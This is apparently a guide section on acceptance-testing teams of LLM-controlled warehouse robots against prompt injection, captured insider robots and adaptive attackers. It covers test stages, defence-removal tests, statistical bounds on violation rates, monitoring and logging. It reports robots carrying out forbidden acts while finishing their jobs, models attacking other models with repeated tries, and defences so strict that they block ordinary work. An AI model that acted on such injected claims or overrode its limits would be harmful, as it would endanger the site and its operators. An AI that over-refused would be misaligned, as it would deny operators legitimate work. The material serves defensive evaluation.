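Published benchmarks cover part of the testing. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists several for single robots, including ASIMOV, which tests whether a robot respects human values, and EIRAD, which tests whether hostile prompts can corrupt a robot's planning.

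*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model for an acceptance test. It covers 18 kinds of harm drawn from industrial robot standards, accident reports and Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with five pairs of instructions for each. Each pair contains one harmful and one ordinary instruction for the same scene, such as entering a restricted area and staying in the public one. A defence that refuses everything therefore scores perfectly on security but very poorly on ordinary work.

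For the crate team, a good pair of test cases is a transfer with a release in the warehouse records and the same transfer without one. RoboJailBench covers instructions to one robot, so the builder has to write tests for messages between robots.

### The acceptance procedure

Most runs can take place in simulation, followed by a smaller number on the real robots with empty crates and nobody nearby. The tester works through five stages:

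1. Ordinary runs without an attacker. These should include genuine approvals, blocked aisles and dropped loads as well as easy deliveries, because true reports of unusual events are the ones a defence is most likely to block.
2. Runs with an outside attacker, using every channel a visitor could use. For the crate team, that means speech at the door and printed labels that a carrier might read.
3. Runs with an inside attacker, capturing each robot in turn. The tester sends false messages in the robot's name and also sends commands straight to its controls. In some runs the captured robot should tell the truth most of the time, since Anand and Pappas studied insiders who lie rarely but by a large amount.
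4. Runs with injected faults, such as a robot out of service, a corrupt position or a lost radio link. The defences need faults too, so the tester should disconnect the release records and crash the dispatch gate.
5. The same runs again with one defence removed at a time.

The tester should judge each run by what happened rather than by what the robots reported. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, a separate program read the true state of the simulated kitchen, because the model that verified finished tasks could be wrong. On a real site, someone can check which robot has the crate.

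If a forbidden act occurs with every defence running, the builder has to fix the cause and restart the count of test runs, because the earlier runs were done on a different system.

### Removing one defence at a time

A removal test measures what a defence contributes while the others are running. Testing four defences this way takes five setups: the complete set and four sets with one defence missing. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all 15 possible combinations of the defences in each stack of four, keeping the original order and using the same tasks, so they could trace failures to particular combinations.

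If violations rise when a defence is missing, that defence was useful. If ordinary work improves without the defence and violations stay the same, the builder should repair it or leave it out.

If removing a defence changes nothing, the attacks may never have reached it, or it may not have been connected. Another defence may also stop the same attacks. In the crate team, the message check and the dispatch gate both look up the release, so the crate may stay safe when either one is missing. A builder who concluded that both were unnecessary and removed them would leave the crate unprotected. The tester should therefore also remove overlapping defences together, in simulation or with the motors disconnected.

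A defence can help an attack. An automated attacker found text that got past Chen and colleagues' four-layer stack in one of ten tasks, but the text chosen for each task failed in all ten when the agent had no defences. One success could be luck, but the stack had changed what the agent read, and the attacker had fitted the text to those changes.

### Replaying identical plans and messages

A team may do better with a check only because its plans happened to be better in those runs. The tester can rule this out by sending identical plans through the versions with and without the check, as Liu and colleagues did with their gate.

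The same method works for messages. Suppose the tester saves 20 messages and gives each one to Carrier 1 with and without a warning. In six cases, the carrier misbehaves only without the warning, and it never misbehaves only with the warning. If the warning had no effect, the chance of all six cases favouring it would be 1 in 64.

Replaying an attack once isn't enough to test a defence when a model decides what to do after the check. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks on language models and replayed each three times against the same model. Only 67.2% of the replays succeeded. A tester who added a defence and replayed each attack once could easily credit the defence with failures that would have happened anyway.

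Replaying saved runs tests only the first decision after the check. If the gate blocks a command, the robots may make a new plan that no saved run contains, so the tester still needs complete runs.

### Results to read together

A low attack success rate can mean that the robots have stopped working. Chen and colleagues' four-layer stack blocked most ordinary work. In 240 attacked runs with that stack, the agent never used a tool that could change anything, so an attacker had nothing to misuse. After the best repair, the agent used such tools in 12.5% of attacked runs and no attack succeeded, which is much better evidence of security.

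| Result | How to count it for the crate team |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of attacked runs with at least one forbidden transfer, report or approval |
| Ordinary work | Share of jobs completed, counted separately with and without an attacker |
| False blocks | Legitimate messages, plans and commands stopped, per job |
| Delay | Time until the last robot finishes, and the longest wait for a moving robot |

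Anyone who reports an attack success rate has to state what it counts, because a rate of 60% per message describes a very different team from a rate of 60% per run. A second survey titled *SoK*, about teams of software agents, found 13 studies that calculated such a rate, but they used different units and definitions of success.

The tester should measure false blocks when everyone is honest. Anand and Pappas designed a check to dispute 5% of honest repeat measurements, then confirmed that rate in a team with no liar. The tester should also measure delay against a baseline. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, planning took an average of 2.2 seconds with the rules in the prompt and 3.0 seconds when the gate was added. The extra 0.8 seconds hardly matters before a delivery starts, but it might be too long for a moving cart.

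An average attack success rate can hide a weak point. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks on an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 27.2% of the time overall, but 100% of the time through group chat and never through online tutorials. Including more attacks through tutorials would have lowered the average without making the agent safer. Each channel, type of attacker and kind of violation therefore needs its own pass mark.

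### How many runs are enough

Even a team with no violations in testing may have a violation rate well above zero. After *n* independent clean runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A team with that true rate would get through *n* runs without a violation only 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | The true violation rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
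| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To show a violation rate below 1%, a team needs 299 runs without a violation against outside attackers and another 299 against inside attackers. If the tester accepts one violation in either set, that set must grow to 473 runs with no other violations. At ten minutes each, 299 simulated runs take about 50 hours on one machine. Real robots could do 59 runs in about ten hours, which is enough to show a rate below 5% if there are no violations.

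The robot studies are much smaller than this. The same formula gives the following limits for some of their perfect results.

| Result | Tests | The true failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: no violations by GPT-4o's planner-started patrol under inside attack | 5 runs | 45% |
| *When Prompts Control Robots*: no forbidden acts by Bob when each robot had its own model call | 5 runs | 45% |
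| Liu and colleagues: no injected faults missed by the gate | 8 missions per testbed | 31% |
| Liu and colleagues: no ordinary missions wrongly blocked | 12 missions per testbed | 22% |
| Liu and colleagues: no failures on real robots | 2 trials | 78% |

Huang and colleagues' patrol had eight possible violations per run, or 40 in total. Treating these as 40 independent tests would lower the bound from 45% to 7%, but a robot that rejects one false claim will probably reject similar claims in the same run. The result also depended on the safety rules in the prompt. Without them, the same team committed an average of six of the eight violations.

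Small samples can also make an attack appear to improve performance. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, a three-robot team completed its task in two of five ordinary runs, but in four of five when an attacker targeted the last robot. The researchers suggest that the other robots worked harder to compensate. Those robots did perform more task actions, but even if the attack had no effect on task completion, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time.

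In the three-run tests of Huang and colleagues' claim-checking gate, violations for item matching under outside attack fell from 6 of 18 attempts to 2 of 18. Even if the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 23% of the time. But violations fell in all six conditions, which would happen only one time in 64 if rises and falls were equally likely. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the gate helps, but weak evidence of how much it helps any particular team.

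A tester comparing two versions of a team needs about 120 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 30% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on identical replays can reduce this number.

All these calculations assume independent runs. In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer nearly every time. Five runs of the same situation may then be almost the same run five times. The usual correction is

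effective runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of repeats of each situation and *r* is the correlation between repeats. With 30 situations, 10 repeats each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. It is better to vary the crate, the wording, the robots' positions and the time of the false claim than to repeat one scene.

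### Attackers who know the defences

More runs don't fix a test that uses the wrong attacks. Zhao and colleagues' defence stopped all 169 attacks in their set, which would give an upper bound of about 1.8% on the attack success rate. But that bound is weak evidence of how well the defence would stop attacks its rules weren't written for.

A fixed set of attacks also doesn't show what an attacker can learn from repeated tries. Jain and colleagues let language models attack other models in 21 office-style scenarios. They tested each defending model 315 times and allowed the attacker up to 15 tries per test.

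| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded on the first try | Attacks that succeeded within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 would have met the 299-run standard for a rate below 1% if attackers had only one try per test, but they would have failed it badly against an attacker who could keep trying. Attackers' success rates were still rising when the tests stopped. Their gains came from learning as well as from repetition. In a separate comparison with 15 tries each, attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 tests, while those without that history succeeded in none.

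For the crate team, the testers should know every defence, the order in which they run and the rules they enforce. They should be able to see how the robots respond, revise their claims and try again, up to the number of tries a real attacker could make. The report should state that limit, because a violation rate after one try doesn't measure the same thing as a rate after 15.

Attacks used to test the defences should target the complete team. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for individual defences, an average of 2.3% succeeded against pairs of defences that included the targeted one. Attacks written for three complete stacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. The stacks weren't all the same, so the comparison isn't exact, but testing each defence separately could make the whole team look safer than it is.

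Several attackers will find more successful inputs than one attacker will. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model, using three times as many tests. Human testers should take part too, because an attacking model may refuse to try some strategies, as Jain and colleagues note.

The robots should have the same memory in testing as they will have in use. In another of Jain and colleagues' comparisons, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when the model had no memory of earlier attempts, and 31.5% when it remembered them. A door robot that forgets what a visitor has just said may be easier to attack than one that can recognise repeated attempts by the same person.

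After a repair, testers need to try new attacks as well as the old ones, because a repair can stop the attack that prompted it without stopping others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt that told models to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in one scenario with forged authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in a scenario about protecting a password.

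### Signs of failure in operation

Acceptance tests can't cover everything that happens on a working site, so someone has to watch for signs that a defence has failed.

The most deceptive failure is one in which a robot finishes its job but does something forbidden along the way. *When Prompts Control Robots* reports that this was common in attacks on teams and happened in 12.5% of attacks on a single robot. The monitor therefore has to compare every action with the job the robot was given.

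Another warning sign is a robot that mentions a hazard its own sensors haven't detected. In the kitchen tests, Bob mentioned contamination up to 20 steps before a forbidden action, although it appeared nowhere in Bob's own observations. This gives a monitor time to intervene. A robot may have a good reason to mention a hazard that a teammate reported, so the monitor should raise an alarm only if it finds no sensor reading or verified message to support the statement.

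A check that never refuses a command may be working on a quiet site, or it may have lost its connection. If testing showed that the gate refuses about one ordinary command in 200, the chance of 1,000 commands without a refusal is 0.995^1000, or less than 1%, so someone should investigate a run that long. The team can also routinely test the gate by requesting the transfer of an empty dummy crate that has no release. If the gate allows the transfer, the team should stop work.

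A change in workload can also reveal a problem. When an attack distracted Bob, Alice's task actions rose by 35%, from 16.6 to 22.4 per run. A busy shift could have the same effect, so such a rise is a reason to check the logs rather than to stop the robots.

### Logging an act back to its message

As Bob's case showed, the robot that carries out a forbidden act may not be the one the attacker reached. Tracing the act to its source requires a log that links each command to the plan that produced it, and each plan to the messages the planner had read.

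The log for measuring how false claims spread already covers each message's sender, receiver, wording and source. For every command, the system should also record:

- the robot, action, target and time, with the number of the plan that led to it
- the complete prompt and answer of the model that chose the action, including whose observations the prompt contained
- the number of each message in that prompt, and of any message it was based on
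- the gate's decision, the rule it applied, and the records and sensor readings it used
- the versions of the model, prompt, map and rules, along with the model's settings.

The robots' clocks have to agree, or the log may put a message after the action it caused. The log also has to be stored where a captured robot can't edit it.

A complete record also needs to show which events depended on which. *SoK* examined 20 evaluations that used full records of what agents did, and only one reported an explicit graph of these dependencies. In the crate example, the graph would trace the gripper command back to the planner's new plan, then to Carrier 1's report, the door robot's message and the visitor.

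Even a complete graph doesn't prove that the visitor's claim caused the transfer. The investigator can test this by rerunning the planner repeatedly on the same prompt, with and without the reports derived from the claim. If the planner orders the transfer nine times out of ten with the reports and never without them, they are very likely the cause. If it orders the transfer just as often without them, the investigator has to look for another cause.

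### When to test again

A sign-off applies only to the system that was tested. The most important reason to retest is a new model. Attacks saved from the old model are a poor test of the new one, which may resist them all and still have weaknesses of its own. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against different models, only 11.8% of the replays succeeded. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks found on Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

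| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, model settings or prompt | All five stages, with newly written attacks |
| New skill | Gate tests for the skill and its order with other skills, plus both kinds of attack |
| New sensor or way to receive text | Outside attacks through that channel, and faults in the sensor |
| New layout | Ordinary runs, injected faults, zone limits and stopping distances |
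| Robot added or given a new role | Ordinary runs, and inside attacks with that robot captured |
| Defence or rule changed | Replays through the old and new versions, ordinary runs and removal tests |

Adding a robot to a team deserves particular care because researchers have rarely studied it. Of the 44 evaluations in *SoK*, 42 used teams whose membership never changed.

Jain and colleagues warn that companies can alter a model or its default settings while customers continue to use it, and some of these changes come without notice. To check for them, a site can replay 20 ordinary jobs and 20 attacks every week. Even if none of the 20 attacks causes a violation, the true violation rate could still be 14%, so the weekly test will catch a large change but can't replace a new sign-off.
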